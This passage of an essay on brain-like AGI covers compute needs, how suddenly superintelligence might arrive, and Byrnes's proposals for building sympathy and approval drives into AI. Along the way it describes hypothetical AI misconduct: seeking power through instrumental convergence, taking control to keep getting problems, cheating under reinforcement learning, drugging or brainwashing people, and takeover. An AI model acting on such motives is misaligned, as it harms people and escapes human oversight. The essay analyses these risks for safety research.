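The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. Carlsmith considered values from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

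| Operations a second | Total over 10<sup>9</sup> seconds | Grok 4's training compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 500 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 times as much |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | One 2,000th as much |

The figure for Grok 4 is also uncertain, because xAI hasn't published a total and Epoch had to infer it. But even if Epoch were wrong by a factor of three, the error would be small compared with the ten-thousandfold range for the brain. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's starting design, and all the failed experiments that engineers would run while looking for theirs. Still, it suggests that large AI companies probably have enough computing power to train a brain-like AGI,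 if someone finds the algorithm.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming machine could run a human-level AGI. He considers 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second a very conservative upper limit on the computation needed, and a gaming card on sale at the time could perform about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A commenter objected that such cards reach their top speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers. Most of the brain's connections are inactive at any given moment, so the same card might run a brain-like network far more slowly.

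Byrnes guesses that training would also take little compute, about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed. One gaming card running at 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second would need over seven years. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips instead, which would take a little over three weeks if each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second without interruption.

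### How sudden the jump would be

Once a brain-like algorithm does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow within two years, and perhaps within a week. He thinks the remaining research would take 30 person-years at most. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, allows for millions of person-years.

He reasons that a language model can look useful early because it is trained on human text, while a brain-like system has to learn nearly everything for itself. By the time such a system can use language and do valuable intellectual work, its designers have solved almost all the problems that could have stopped its development. Making it superhuman might then require only more neurons, faster chips, or copies that share what they learn. If the designers got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers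 for a trick the brain uses.

A commenter's reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that brain-like AI would become powerful more slowly than the post predicts. Engineers will probably find an inefficient version of the algorithm first and run it in an enormous data centre, long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They could also combine it with imitation or with existing language models, which would make it useful sooner and at a lower level of ability. A simple core algorithm doesn't guarantee quick progress either. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet engineers took many years to bring those models to their current performance.

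AlphaZero isn't a perfect precedent for a sudden jump, because Go programs spent many years passing through the human range before it arrived. The commenter estimates that a self-taught Go program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to far better than any human. That is a rise of about 5.5 standard deviations on the scale of human players. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computing power around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same rise would require

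10<sup>5.5/1.2</sup> ≈ 38,000 times as much computing power.

If a system needed 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to reach a skilled human level, as Byrnes's guess suggests, it would then need about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> to become strongly superhuman without better algorithms, which is more than Grok 4 used. A large company could run that many operations, but someone with ten chips couldn't.

This matters for control because Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence once the method is known. Governments that watched only the biggest data centres would then miss most of these groups. If the commenter is right, the most dangerous systems would first appear where governments could find them.

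The history of borrowing from the brain doesn't settle who is right. Convolution took decades to succeed, but for much of that time engineers lacked the computing power and data it needed. They now have both, so a new algorithm could spread much faster. But Byrnes acknowledges that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that none has produced a simulation with any practical use. A simple algorithm that can do everything the cortex does could exist without anyone being close to finding it. Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away.

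### Whether dangerous drives have to be copied

Some researchers think a brain-like machine would be safe as long as nobody copied the brain's worst drives. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Numenta co-founder Jeff Hawkins compares intelligence to a map, which can show the way to a town but has no goals of its own. He argues that designers would have to add goals deliberately. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise separates intelligence from the desire to dominate, which he attributes to natural selection. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019.

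Byrnes agrees that intelligence and drives are separate, but he doesn't find this reassuring. People want AI that can invent things and run factories, which involves trying a plan, noticing when it fails and trying another. In his view, a machine will do this only if it wants the result. Many goals then give it a reason to seek power. An AI that was merely curious might realise that people could stop giving it interesting problems, and take control of its situation to prevent that. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals lead to the same intermediate aims.

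Because of instrumental convergence, a machine could seek power without a drive to dominate, but not every machine necessarily would. Byrnes thinks an AI could care about how it acts, such as whether it is honest, as well as what it achieves. Such preferences can rule out plans that would otherwise work, but nobody knows how to reliably give them to a brain-like AGI.

Leaving out the innate drives would also leave out the good ones. Hawkins associates aggression with the older parts of the brain and nobler aims with the cortex. Byrnes points out that researchers have found cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to caring for young and seeking company, as well as cells involved in aggression. If kindness comes from the steering subsystem too, engineers can't get it by copying the cortex alone.

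Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI without social drives would learn about people without caring about them. A human hunter can likewise understand what an animal wants and still kill it. If the AGI saw a man queueing for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, and perhaps what the man wanted. It would have no reason to queue unless it wanted ice cream itself, and no reason to mind if the man got none.

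Language models differ from brain-like AI because pre-training turns behaviour in text directly into behaviour they produce. Text contains a lot of sincere kindness, so the models imitate that too. If Byrnes is right, language models may well have more human-like motives than an AI built like the brain, and making AI more brain-like would remove a source of safety.

Language models may be losing some of the kindness they learn from text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to succeed. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post objects that nobody can say how quickly this training dilutes that kindness, and Byrnes agrees that he can't calculate a limit. The motives of language models and brain-like AI may therefore differ less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

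An AI's motives might not have to be human-like to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. This is an easier target than a complete human conscience. The essay acknowledges that its argument doesn't address every standard worry, such as an AI that finds a harmful plan its rules happen to permit.

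### Building in human kindness

Byrnes spent years trying to work out how the human brain produces compassion, and in 2024 he published a sketch of an answer. He is now exploring whether programmers could build something similar into an AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two proposed drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that other people approve of you, and is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, according to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Byrnes would leave out the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or want to provoke a fight.

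Even good drives like sympathy and the desire for approval could go badly wrong in a powerful AI. An AI with only sympathy might forcibly drug everyone into permanent bliss. It might also sympathise with the wrong things, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears while ignoring people. An AI that wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. In humans, the two drives partly correct each other, because someone who wants to be proud of how she treats people won't drug them against their will.

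But humans also live among others with comparable power, who can catch and shame them. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines being caught. A superintelligence might never have reason to imagine this. In a debate with himself, his optimistic side answers that people also take pride in their virtues when nobody could find out. The evidence from powerful rulers is mixed, since some remain fairly restrained while many become much worse. A machine with human-like motives could therefore still be a threat, because people also seek power and often misuse it.

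Byrnes guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and following norms amount to dozens to hundreds of lines of computer code. If so, researchers would have little code to reproduce, but nobody has written it, and his proposed brain circuit for the two rewards is still a hypothesis. Human drives also develop in a human body over a human childhood, so even a correct copy might have different effects in a machine that learned in three weeks.

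### Safety methods from brain science

Brain science could also make AI safer without being the source of the AI's motives. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues start from the observation that people usually cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. They propose, among other things, training AI on brain recordings, trying to infer what the brain's learning process rewards, and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect AI networks.

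The last proposal has the best evidence so far, because a theory of the brain helped researchers find the J-space in Claude. Using human data also has some support, since it made Linsley and colleagues' vision networks respond more like people to deceptive images. But human-like vision wouldn't stop an AI from having dangerous goals.

Ali Minai's 2025 paper on "bounded alignment" argues that people should base their expectations of AGI's safety on the general intelligence found in animals, especially humans. This is sensible advice for anyone who expects perfect obedience, since no human organisation gets that from its staff. But it offers limited comfort about takeover. A company can survive an occasional dishonest employee because, unlike an AI, the employee can't make a million copies of himself.

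One finding about the brain can affect both what an AI can do and what it tries to do. The table separates these effects only roughly, since researchers haven't measured most of them.

| Finding | Probable effect on capability | Probable effect on motives or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| How the cortex learns from little data | Could raise it a great deal | Doesn't supply good motives, and cheap training would make AI harder to monitor |
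| How the brain keeps learning throughout life | Could raise it | Motives might change after developers had tested them |
| How innate circuits produce compassion | Probably small | Could help developers write a safer reward function |
| How the brain shares information between its parts | Uncertain | Helps researchers inspect a model |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds an AGI capable of takeover by a certain date, and a 50% chance that such an AGI would have dangerous motives. The chance of both is 5%. Now suppose a discovery about the brain raises the first chance to 20% and lowers the second to 30%. The chance of both rises to 6%, even though any such AGI is less likely to have dangerous motives. The discovery would reduce the overall danger only if it cut the chance of dangerous motives below 25%.

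Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the circuits behind human kindness before they understand how the cortex learns. This order still carries risk. He also considers curiosity an innate drive, and an AI probably needs something like it to become capable, so research on the steering subsystem could help engineers build a brain-like AGI as well as make it safe.
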